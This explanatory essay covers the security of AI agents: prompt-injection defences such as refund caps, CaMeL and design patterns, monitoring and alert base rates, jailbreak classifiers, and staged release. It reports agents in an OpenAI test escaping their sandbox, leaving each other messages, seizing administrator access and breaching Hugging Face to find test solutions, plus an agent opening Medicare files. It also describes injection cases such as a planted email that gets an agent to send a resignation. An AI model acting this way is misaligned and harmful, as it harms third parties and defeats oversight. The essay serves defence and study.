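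A cap limits only the type of harm it applies to, so a limit on refunds does not stop an agent from revealing customers' addresses. An attacker can also use up the day's $1,000 by nine in the morning, leaving honest customers to wait until the next day for their refunds. That is a nuisance, but the company can fix it with an apology and a late refund.

### An agent that reads email and issues refunds

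A hypothetical online furniture shop has an AI agent that reads customers' emails, looks up their orders, issues refunds and sends replies. Anyone can email the shop and attempt a prompt injection, and developers have no complete fix for such attacks.

David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) compares prompt injection to an older problem called the confused deputy, in which an outsider tricks a program into misusing its authority on their behalf. Someone emailing the furniture agent, for example, could trick it into issuing a refund that they have no authority to issue themselves. Programmers can usually fix this problem in ordinary software, but David C regards language models as "inherently confusable". He therefore suggests that designers ask what would happen if an attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. Without any limits on this agent, the attacker could refund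 every order the shop has ever taken and copy its customers' names and addresses.

His main advice is to constrain the agent with deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary software that applies fixed rules. The shop could put such a program between the agent and the payment system. Before each refund, the program would check that:

- the order exists and the customer has paid for it;
- the shop has not already refunded it;
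- the amount is no more than the customer paid, and no more than $100;
- the money is going back to the card that the customer used.

No email can make this program break its rules, because it doesn't read email. The rule about the card probably helps the most, since a stranger gains nothing from sending money to somebody else's card. A customer can still lie to get a refund for their own order, as they could with a human employee.

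David C also cites a rule from a conversation between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista on X. When a language model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. If it reads material from several parties, its privileges should drop to those of the least trusted one. A stranger may ask the furniture shop for a refund but may not issue one, so after reading a stranger's email, the agent should be able to submit a refund request and nothing more.

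If the shop applies this rule strictly, it loses the automatic refunds it wanted the agent for. It can restore most of them by letting the rule-checking program approve any request that passes its four tests and sending the rest to staff. Only the program and the staff can then authorize payments, and the agent just fills in the form.

He also recommends logging, possibly including everything the model reads and writes and every tool call. Attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works, so a run of failed tool calls may be an early sign of one. A log doesn't limit damage by itself, but staff can use it to find which refunds to investigate and reverse.

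David C is much less keen on blocking known malicious phrases, because attackers can reword them endlessly. He also warns buyers about any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing agents with people. OpenAI has found that the most effective attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the tricks that con artists use on employees. One attack that outside researchers reported to the company in 2025 worked in half of the tests. OpenAI considers filters that sort incoming text into harmless and malicious a weak defence against such attacks, because they would have to detect a lie, often without the necessary context.

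Employers expect some customers to mislead support staff, so they use software that limits how much an employee can refund. OpenAI recommends asking what controls would apply to a person in an AI agent's position and then applying them to the agent.

The post also borrows a method from conventional security engineering, which looks for sources and sinks. A source is any way for an attacker to influence the system, and a sink is any ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. An attacker needs both. The furniture agent's main source is its incoming email, and its sinks are the refund tool and the replies it sends. The shop could remove the source by letting the agent read only the shop's product manuals, or remove the sinks by letting it do nothing except sort emails into folders. If the shop wants to keep both, it has to put a check between them.

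OpenAI describes one such check in ChatGPT, called Safe Url. It checks whether the assistant is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. If so, ChatGPT either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to find another way to do the task. OpenAI reports that most attacks of this kind fail earlier because the model refuses to go along with them. It doesn't report how often the model refuses or how often Safe Url misses a transfer, so its post is better evidence of how a large developer thinks about the problem than of how well the check works.

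Unlike human staff, copies of one agent share its flaws. If the shop runs 50 copies, it needs a limit on their total refunds as well as any limit for each copy or customer.

### Planning before reading

The refund checks protect the shop's money, but the agent can still misuse its other tools, for example by emailing one customer's address to another. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues tackled this wider problem in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) with a design called CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), in which the system decides what to do before it reads anything an attacker might have written.

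CaMeL uses two language models, an arrangement Willison proposed earlier. Suppose the furniture shop's manager asks the system to go through today's emails and refund everyone whose returned furniture has reached the warehouse.

1. A privileged model reads the manager's request and a description of the available tools, but none of the emails. It writes a short program: fetch today's emails, find the order number in each one, look up the order, and refund it if the warehouse has the furniture.
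2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. To find an order number, the interpreter passes the email to a quarantined model, which has no tools. The interpreter stores the answer under a name such as "order number", and the privileged model never sees what it contains.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its origin and with who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later paper that builds on the design, explains. It also keeps track of which values depend on which others.
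5. Before each tool call, a policy written as ordinary code examines the call, the values in it and their labels, and then allows or refuses it. The shop's policy could require the amount and the card number to come from its own order records and never from an email.

A malicious email can still fool the quarantined model, but only into producing a wrong value. It can't add a step to the program, so it can't make the system send out the customer list unless the manager's request involved sending it. Engineers call this property control-flow integrity. A wrong value may still lead the program down the wrong existing branch, such as paying a refund instead of withholding it. The policies are meant to limit what a wrong value can do.

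CaMeL doesn't check whether an email is true. In this example, the warehouse records show whether it is. If the manager had asked for a refund for everyone who reports a broken chair, a customer could lie and the system would pay while following its plan perfectly. The shop still needs its $100 limit for such cases.

The guarantee also covers only one agent at a time. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) studied systems in which a lead agent delegates work to others. In one test, three agents that each ran CaMeL had to send a colleague a summary of some job applicants. They sent it, but also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The lead agent had treated a piece of text as untrusted data, but when it passed the text on as part of a request, the next agent took the whole request as a trusted instruction.

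Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this weakness is general. If a system contains at least two such agents and any of its tools returns untrusted data, that data can change what the system does for at least one request. The proof assumes that users can ask for any tool or combination of tools. This assumption is mild for a general assistant but may not hold for agents with a short list of permitted requests.

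Their fix, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two separate channels, one for instructions and one for data, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. In tests on five models, with 949 attack cases each, attacks succeeded on average 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and 0% with multi-CaMeL.

Without CaMeL, the attack success rate varied widely between models, from 36.1% against GPT-4.1 and 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro to 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and zero against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that the zero may only reflect the attacks used in this test, since people who adapt their attacks to the model have had some success against every leading model in large-scale trials. Ilia Shumailov, one of the team, also helped design CaMeL, though the paper's main finding is a flaw in it.

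### Simpler designs

Some agents can be secured without an interpreter and two models. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe six designs in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, all based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so they ask what useful work a more restricted agent could do.

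| Design | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Trigger the wrong action from the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads outside data | Change what goes into an action, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and may return only a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get their own document misclassified |
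| Dual LLM | A model with tools never sees outside text, and a model without tools reads it | Corrupt the values that the second model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, and ordinary software runs it | Corrupt the data that passes between steps |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Influence the lookup that the prompt leads to |

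CaMeL is an example of "code, then execute". The furniture shop could use an action selector for routine questions. If a customer asks about their last order or their password, the model only chooses whether to send a link to the order or to the settings page. An attacker who fully controls that choice can make the shop send the wrong link.

Map-reduce suits jobs with many documents. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an agent that collects this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. If one model reads all the files, instructions in a malicious file might make it send other files to the attacker. If a separate model reads each file and can only answer whether that file is an invoice, the instructions can at most get the malicious file counted as one, which the attacker could also have done by submitting a real invoice.

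They expect the loss of usefulness to vary a lot between jobs, although they don't measure it. They expect little loss for an assistant that handles email and a calendar, since its sequence of actions should rarely depend on what an email contains. An agent that answers questions from a database loses more. If it can't look at the results of its first query, it won't know to try another when they don't answer the question.

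Another option is to ask the user to approve each important action. This is easy for someone reading a draft email at a desk, but much harder for someone listening to it through a phone. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also point out that tired or overloaded people approve things they shouldn't. A shop employee who has to confirm 300 refunds a day is unlikely to check the last hundred carefully.

### What the limits cost in completed tasks

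Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on 112 professional tasks that involve several agents. CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average across the five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two. The reductions are probably smaller for the strongest models because they are better at writing a complete plan in advance.

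Suppose the furniture shop's agent handles 1,000 tasks a month, each task saves $10 of staff time, and ten of the emails it reads contain an attack. On the five-model averages, CaMeL would leave staff with 216 more tasks, which would cost $2,160, and prevent about 1.3 successful attacks. By this rough calculation, CaMeL is worth using if a successful attack costs the shop more than about $1,700.

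With the two strongest models, CaMeL costs only $1,340 a month. But attacks on those models succeeded 0.75% of the time on average, so CaMeL would prevent one successful attack about every 13 months, and each would have to cause about $18,000 in losses to justify the expense. If attackers who adapt to the model could succeed 10% of the time, CaMeL would prevent one success a month, and the break-even loss would fall to $1,340. CaMeL's value depends heavily on how often determined attackers succeed against the best models, which a fixed set of attacks can't measure. These estimates are also rough because the task and attack figures come from different sets of tests.

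Other researchers have found much higher costs. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, point out that only 6 of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, the standard test for these defenses, require an agent to change its plan along the way. A system that fixes its plan at the start does well on such a test. They wrote 60 longer tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life, all of which require replanning. Every task also contains a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page that tells the agent to log in first. These are their results for agents running on GPT-4o:

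| Defense | Tasks completed with no attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 38% |
| Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text for the model | 55% | 28% |
| Progent, which keeps adjusting the agent's access to tools | 7% | 2% |
| DRIFT, which plans first but can approve changes to the plan | 30% | 1% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL also completed none of the tasks with the three other models that Li and colleagues report in detail. But they chose tasks that nobody can plan fully in advance, so the result shows how badly a fixed plan does on tasks it doesn't suit, and is weak evidence about ordinary office work. They also told every agent to finish without asking the user for confirmation, because agents that stopped to ask scored badly. In practice, asking is one of the main ways a restricted agent gets past a step it didn't foresee. GPT-4o is now an old model, but Li and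 colleagues found that the defenses did little better with newer ones.

DRIFT had more encouraging results, stopping nearly all of the attacks while keeping more than half of the undefended agent's usefulness. However, Li and colleagues tested it with a generic attack that they admit is weak against the latest models.

*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports another comparison on newly written cases. Attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time with no defense and 2.5% with CaMeL, which completed 27.5% of the tasks. PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and remove injected instructions, let through 7.5% of the attacks and completed 90% of the tasks. All the percentages are multiples of 2.5, which suggests only about 40 cases. If so, CaMeL let through one attack and PromptArmor three, a difference that could easily be chance.

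Most shops would choose PromptArmor on those numbers alone, but its protection depends on a language model recognising each attack, so it has the problem of the 500 attempts. An attacker who finds wording that it misses can use that wording again. CaMeL's restriction on adding steps doesn't depend on recognising attacks. A shop could also run PromptArmor and keep its cap on refunds. PromptArmor would catch most attacks cheaply, and the cap would limit the money lost to the rest.

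### When the limits remove the point of the agent

People want AI agents largely because they can handle situations that nobody planned for. A company that restricts its agent to steps somebody could have listed in advance may end up with an expensive version of an ordinary program. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues concede this for an assistant that organises files on a computer. Restricting it to a fixed set of commands makes it immune to injected instructions, but programmers then have to do most of the work in designing those commands, and the assistant mostly loses its ability to find files from a vague description.

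OpenAI is more optimistic about unrestricted agents. It expects a "maximally intelligent" model to resist social engineering better than a person does. But such a model won't be feasible or affordable for every application, it says, and it recommends that developers limit their agents in the meantime. Limits may be useful even for a very intelligent model, just as companies limit what their most intelligent employees can spend without a second signature.

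The objection is much stronger against limits on how an agent plans than against limits on what it can ultimately do. If 95% of the furniture shop's refunds are under $100, the cap sends one refund in 20 to a person and doesn't restrict how the agent handles the rest. A fixed plan restricts every task, including the harmless ones. It makes sense to start with caps, checks against records and narrow access, and to add a fixed plan only where the remaining damage would be too great.

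For some uses, no combination of safeguards will be good enough. A bank might want an agent to read email from strangers and transfer any sum to any account. A cap low enough to make the worst case tolerable would block the large transfers the bank wants the agent to make, and a fixed list of recipients would prevent payments to anyone new. David C says that a system whose security can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. The bank could still let the agent draft transfers for an employee to check and send.

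His answer works best when the organisation that accepts the risk would also suffer the harm. The furniture shop loses its own money on false refunds, so it has good reason to set a sensible cap. If its agent reveals customers' home addresses, though, most of the harm falls on the customers, and the shop may tolerate a risk that they would not.

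## Detecting failures and responding in time

When no cap covers a harm, as when the furniture shop's agent sends a customer's address to a stranger, the damage depends on how quickly somebody notices the failure and stops it. These delays are the time to detect and the time to contain in the formula for expected harm.

Suppose the shop's agent starts putting the wrong customers' addresses in its replies at 9:00 one morning. The shop's response might go like this:

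1. Logging: the system keeps a copy of every reply from 9:00 onwards.
2. Alert: at 9:20 a scanning program finds an address that doesn't match the order and flags it.
3. Triage: at 11:00 an employee opens the alert and works out that the problem is real.
4. Decision: at 13:00 a manager agrees to switch the agent off.
5. Fix: the next day, programmers correct the fault and restart the agent.
6. Notice: the shop tells the customers whose addresses it revealed.

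The time to detect is two hours, because nobody knew about the failure until the employee read the alert. The time to contain is another two hours. A better scanner could save at most 20 minutes. The shop could save up to an hour and 40 minutes by paging the employee as soon as the alert appears, and up to two hours by letting her switch the agent off herself.

Notifying the people affected comes last on the list, but it can be urgent. A customer hiding from a violent former partner needs to be told the same day if a stranger has obtained her address.

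### When almost every alert is false

Paging someone for every alert works only if a reasonable share of the alerts are real. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million conversations a day and 10 of them are harmful. A detector that catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will catch an average of 9.9 harmful conversations a day and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alert in 1,000 is real.

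If a person needs ten minutes to review an alert, the company needs more than 200 full-time reviewers. Each would see a real case about once every 21 working days. Few people would stay alert through a thousand false alarms, so reviewers would probably miss some of the real cases too.

Companies can reduce this problem by reviewing alerts in layers. Suppose a slower and more expensive model rereads everything the detector flags, and passes on 95% of the real cases but only 1% of the false alarms. Human reviewers then receive about 9.4 real cases and 100 false ones each day, so one alert in 12 is real. Reviewing them all takes about 18 hours of work. However, the company misses one more harmful conversation every two days because the second model wrongly dismisses some real cases.

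The calculation assumes that the slower model doesn't share the detector's mistakes. Many false alarms will come from people such as toxicologists and crime novelists, whose questions look suspicious to any reader. If the slower model passes on 20% of the false alarms instead of 1%, human reviewers get 2,000 of them a day, and only about one alert in 200 is real. Later layers also can't catch a harmful conversation that the detector never flagged.

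Another approach is to count the alarms on each account. Suppose the 10 million conversations come from 2 million people who have five each. If false alarms are random, only about 20 innocent people a day will get two or more. Someone who has five harmful conversations will almost certainly get at least two. This works badly for the toxicologist, whose false alarms are not random, and it misses an attacker who spreads the attempts over several accounts.

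The company also has trouble checking the 99% figure. If it reads 10,000 unflagged conversations at random to look for misses, it should expect to find almost none, even if the detector is catching nothing. It can test the detector on attacks its staff write, but real attackers may write different ones.

The right threshold for an alert depends on what happens next. Refusing to answer 10,000 harmless questions a day annoys about one user in 200, but reporting 10,000 innocent people to the police would be unacceptable. A company can therefore let software block an answer on weak evidence, but require a person to review the case before the company closes an account or contacts anyone about the user.

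### Rapid response to jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give answers its developer trained it to refuse. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers watch for new jailbreaks and block them quickly, since nobody could build a model that resisted them all. They tested how much a defence could learn from a few examples. A language model wrote many variations on each example, which the defence used to adapt.

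The best of the five defences tested retrained a classifier that screens prompts. After it had seen one example of each jailbreak strategy, attacks using those strategies succeeded less than 1/240 as often as before, and attacks using unfamiliar variants succeeded less than 1/15 as often.

These results cover only the fix, because the experiment started with an example of the jailbreak. A developer first has to find that example among 10 million conversations, and *Rapid Response* doesn't measure how long that takes. The models and jailbreaks it tested are also old now.

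Later work has tested classifiers closer to those that companies deploy. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025) screened prompts and answers for help with weapons, mainly chemical and biological ones. They increased refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to break a demonstration version. Of 339 participants, four got through all eight levels, and one of them used a single approach that worked on every question, known as a universal jailbreak.

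*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system with layers like those in the example above. A classifier that needs little compute reads everything and passes suspicious exchanges to one that needs more. The system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. At 10 million conversations a day, that would mean about 5,000 refusals, compared with 38,000 extra refusals at the older rate. False alarms can therefore be kept to half the 0.1% in the example, at least for a narrow list of topics.

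Attackers have improved as well. Davies and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) that an automated attack had found universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's classifiers. But the attack triggers many flags while searching for a jailbreak that works. The researchers therefore recommend monitoring across many interactions, because a defender who judges each one separately will miss the pattern. This is good evidence for monitoring accounts as well as conversations, though an attacker can make the pattern harder to see by using many accounts.

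### OpenAI's response loop for Atlas

A developer can shorten the time to detect by finding an attack before any criminal does. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a way of doing this for the agent in its Atlas browser, which can read web pages, click and type on a user's behalf. The loop has three parts:

- Automated search: OpenAI trained a language model to write prompt injections. It tries each one on a simulated copy of the browser agent, sees how the agent reasoned and acted, and revises the attack.
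- Retraining: OpenAI trains a new version of the agent on the attacks that succeed, giving priority to those that the current version fails to resist.
- Changes around the model: engineers use records of the attacks to improve monitoring, the safety instructions that the agent receives and other safeguards.

In one of the attacks it found, someone plants a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent reads the email, follows its instructions and sends the user's resignation to the chief executive.

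OpenAI's automated attacker has access to the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders can't see. This should help OpenAI find weaknesses before they do. By December 2025, OpenAI had used the loop to train a new version of the agent and given it to all Atlas users. OpenAI can also feed real attacks into the loop when it discovers them.

The post gives no success rate for attacks before or after the update, no time from discovery to fix and no count of real attacks. Those numbers determine how many attacks succeed. Suppose an attack works 5% of the time and criminals try it 1,000 times a day. A fix that takes ten days lets 500 attacks succeed, while a fix that takes one day lets 50 succeed. If the fix only reduces the success rate to 1%, another ten succeed every day afterwards. OpenAI claims the loop shows "early promise", and the resignation example shows that the search finds attacks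 worth fixing, but readers can't calculate from the post how much safer Atlas users became.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability, and ran them in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find solutions to the test. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

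OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's own reconstruction give the following sequence, with times in UTC:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission. At about this time, an OpenAI team notices unauthorised internet access and agents leaving each other messages. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. On-call staff trace it to an ExploitGym run and advise that the run need not stop. |
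| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken administrator-level control of an internal service. They take it offline and rebuild it. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber evaluations. |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again. |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents obtain internal data from a Hugging Face production server. |
| 13 July, 14:14 | The agents' last recorded action, after Hugging Face cuts their network access. |
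| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it. |
| 19 July, 12:03 | OpenAI's monitoring tool raises an alert about activity in OpenAI's own systems. |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI staff begin stopping the ExploitGym runs. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and informs Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement publicly. |

People at OpenAI saw signs of trouble three times before the attack, the earliest 46 days before. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. Logs and alerts brought each problem to somebody's attention, but triage, decision-making and communication between teams were weaker. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the 5 July incident didn't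 know about the message board that another team had seen in May. They fixed the service and revoked exposed credentials, and agents were back on the internet less than two days after the rebuilt service came online.

Warnings look clearer in hindsight, and OpenAI doesn't report how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless, so outsiders can't tell how unusual these looked at the time. They also have to rely mostly on OpenAI's account of what its staff missed. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published an independent analysis, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, a period that excludes all three warnings.

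On 19 July, staff began stopping the runs about five and a half hours after the alert. During that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and obtained administrator control of a research cluster. That response was slow for agents that work around the clock, because the further damage per hour, r, can be very large, though it would be respectable against many human intruders.

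OpenAI was also slow to realise that it was responsible. According to its report, it first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a worried customer. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on OpenAI's conference talk, dates this to 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials it had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them during its own response to the attack. This was nine days after the agents first got into Hugging Face and a week after Hugging Face stopped them.

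### How Hugging Face responded

The agents were inside Hugging Face for about two and a half days, over a weekend. Its security tools picked up signals during the attack, and its AI triage system combined them. But according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the system didn't raise the severity of the alert, so no one was paged. The security company Anzenna points out in *The agent was cheating on a test* that Hugging Face hasn't given the time of the alert, so outsiders can't calculate the delay. Hugging Face has since changed its system to page a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

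The base-rate problem also appears within a single attack. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions by the agents, most of which failed. In passages skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company explains that the successful steps were hidden among the failures. Its staff had to connect weak signals from several systems while the agents were still trying new approaches.

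False alarms in other companies' safeguards then delayed the investigation. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says its staff tried to analyse the attack logs with leading commercial models, but the models' filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attacks. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they could run on their own machines, and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and test such a model before they need it. This advice is sensible, and the incident shows that a false refusal can be much more than a minor annoyance when the person refused is trying to stop an attack.

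The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private code repositories and read five datasets connected with the tests. One agent copied a small amount of private data into a public dataset. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models or software that its users download. According to SANS, a security training organisation, Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because staff couldn't tell leftover test code from real malicious software. Much of the recovery work therefore came from uncertainty about what the agents had done. Good logs can reduce that work even when they don't stop the attack.

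### A rule for acting on uncertain alerts

Besides pausing some of its training, OpenAI has changed how it responds to alerts. It now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when its monitors find worrying behaviour. It expects the people paged to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, by contrast, the run continued even though staff had found that agents were misusing an internal service.

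This rule is affordable only if most alerts are real or easy to dismiss. Suppose a pause costs $10,000, and one in 20 of the alerts that staff can't dismiss is real. OpenAI would spend $200,000 on pauses for each real incident it stopped, which is cheap compared with an attack on another company. If only one in 1,000 were real, it would spend $10 million per incident. Layered review therefore makes a strict pausing rule much more practical.

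OpenAI says that its current monitoring of models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out while working, would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI improved its monitors with hindsight about this incident and doesn't give their false alarm rate, so the claim is weaker evidence than catching something new would be. Even a timely page would have helped only if the person who received it had stopped the run.

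### The Medicare files in Australia

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the agent opened the files.

OpenAI took between 44 and 74 days to find out, depending on which day in August it did so, and then another 10 to 40 days to tell the government. Better monitoring could have shortened only the first delay, because OpenAI already knew what had happened by the time the second began.

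This kind of failure may be harder to notice than the one at Hugging Face, where agents took thousands of actions and caused an outage at OpenAI along the way. An agent that opens a file may leave only a line in a log. Nobody can undo the reading of a confidential file, but an owner who learns of it early can close the gap that let the agent in, check whether anyone else has used it, and warn anyone the files concern. An owner who hasn't noticed the intrusion can't do any of this until the developer gets in touch.

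### Incident-reporting deadlines

Several governments now set deadlines for reporting serious AI incidents. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it, as OpenAI has, can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

| Rule | Deadline for the first report |
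|---|---|
| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 days for a death; 15 days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment |
| California, SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours |

OpenAI informed Hugging Face on the day it made the connection and the public a day later, faster than any deadline that might apply to such an attack. Its notice to Australia took at least ten days, longer than New York's 72 hours or the EU's five days for a cybersecurity breach. That notice would have met California's 15-day deadline only if OpenAI learned of the incident on or after 26 August.

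This comparison is only a yardstick, because the rules may not cover either incident. SB 53 applies mainly to incidents that involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could disagree about whether the Hugging Face attack meets that test. The EU's category of serious cybersecurity breaches fits the attack better, though the main model involved was an internal model OpenAI had not put on the market. The RAISE Act wasn't yet in force.

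All three sets of deadlines also concern reports to public authorities, and none sets a time limit for telling the organisation or person harmed. Data protection laws fill part of this gap when an incident exposes personal information, but a company whose source code has been copied may have no such protection.

A more basic weakness is that the deadlines start only when the developer learns of the incident. A company that takes 60 days to notice a failure and reports it two days later has met every deadline in the table except perhaps California's 24 hours. A company that monitors more closely has to report sooner, which creates a slight incentive to monitor less. The EU code helps because it calls for the start and end dates of each incident. A regulator can calculate from these how long the developer took to notice, and could publish that figure or set a standard for it.

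Even a prompt report will often come too late to help contain the incident. The agents spent less than 58 hours inside Hugging Face, so a company with 72 hours to report could have waited until the attack was over and still met its deadline. Other companies could still use the report to search their own logs for the same intruder.

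## Releasing in stages to find failures while they are small

In a staged release, the developer gives a new version to a few users, checks the results, and enlarges the group only if the results are good enough. If a faulty system reaches everyone at once, even a quick response comes too late for some users. Releasing in stages limits N, the number of uses in the formula for expected harm, while the developer is still finding out how large p is.

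### Shadow deployment, canary release and wider access

*Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (Alenezi, 2026) describes the usual steps in a staged release. In a shadow deployment, the new version receives real requests and the developer records its answers, but users see only the old version's answers. In a canary release, a small share of users get the new version, and the developer compares its quality, speed and cost with the old one's. Developers also run A/B tests, which give two groups of users different versions to see which does better on a measure such as sales or satisfaction.

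The furniture shop could introduce a new version of its refund agent like this:

| Stage | Who gets the new version | What the shop measures | What stops the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow | Nobody; staff read its proposed replies and refunds | How often it disagrees with the old agent, and which of them was right | It is wrong more often than the old agent |
| Canary | One customer in ten | Wrong refunds, complaints, time per email | Any reply with another customer's address, or more wrong refunds than before |
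| Wider access | Half of all customers, then everyone | The same, plus the workload for staff | The same, or staff can't keep up |

Shadow deployment puts no customer at risk, but it suits a chatbot's single answers better than an agent's long tasks. The shop never sends the new agent's first reply, so it can't see how the customer would have responded or what the agent would have done next. Shankar and colleagues gave the reason for going beyond shadow deployment in the title of an interview study that Alenezi cites, "we have no idea how models will behave in production until production".

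The shop should fill in the last column before the trial begins, because a manager who wants to launch can usually find an excuse for a bad result. Cloudflare, whose network carries and protects the traffic of many websites, has such a rule for its software. According to *Code Orange* (2025), each team must define in advance which measurements count as success or failure, how the release will widen, and what happens if a step fails. New software goes first to the company's employees, then to a growing percentage of customers, starting with those who don't pay. If a measurement looks wrong, the system automatically goes back to the old version.

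### How many uses it takes to see a failure

Suppose each use of a system fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of seeing at least one failure in n uses is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose a chatbot has 10 million sessions a day, and a new version has a fault that causes one serious failure per million sessions. A canary release to 1% of sessions covers 100,000 a day, so the chance of seeing the fault on the first day is 1 − 0.999999^100,000, or about 9.5%. The first day will probably show no sign of it. If the company then releases the new version to everyone, it should expect ten failures a day. To have a 95% chance of seeing the fault during the canary release, the company needs about 3 million sessions, which takes 30 days at 1%.

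Canaries are much better at finding common faults. If a fault makes one session in 1,000 fail, 3,000 sessions give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, and the canary handles that many in about 43 minutes. With an immediate full release, the same fault would cause 10,000 failures in a day.

The company could also find the rare fault in three days by using 10% of sessions instead of 1%. The first failure takes a million sessions on average, whatever the size of the canary. A smaller canary reduces the number of failures that follow, which is most useful to a company that is slow to respond. If staff need two days to notice the first failure and stop the release, they should expect 0.2 further failures with a 1% canary, two with a 10% canary and 20 with a full release.

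A company whose canary has shown no failures will want to know how bad the system could still be. The usual approach is to find the value of p at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p this gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. Statisticians call this 95% upper bound on the failure rate the rule of three. After 100,000 sessions without a failure, the bound is three failures per 100,000. The true rate may be far lower, but it could also be high enough to cause 300 failures a day after full release.

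Alenezi similarly defines a sound check as one that keeps the chance of accepting an unacceptable system below a limit chosen in advance. With a limit of 5%, a company that tests 100 bad updates could still let about five through.

These figures hold only if somebody notices every failure. If users report only one in ten, the company needs ten times as many sessions, so the 30-day canary becomes a 300-day one. Small companies take much longer to collect enough data. The furniture shop handles 1,000 tasks a month, so it would need 250 years to reach 3 million. It has to rely on its supplier's testing to find rare failures and on its own caps to limit the damage.

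### What a clean trial can miss

Attackers can wait for the full release, because someone who discovers how to make a new agent leak private data will gain more by using the trick then than during a 1% release. A month without attacks then shows only that nobody chose to attack that month, and the 3/n bound doesn't apply. A developer can get better evidence by paying people about as skilled as the real attackers to attack the canary.

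Some harms take longer to appear than the trial lasts. A lonely person who talks to a chatbot every evening may be happier after a week but more isolated after a year. The developer could keep a small group on the old version for many months and compare them with users of the new one, but few companies want to maintain an old version for that long.

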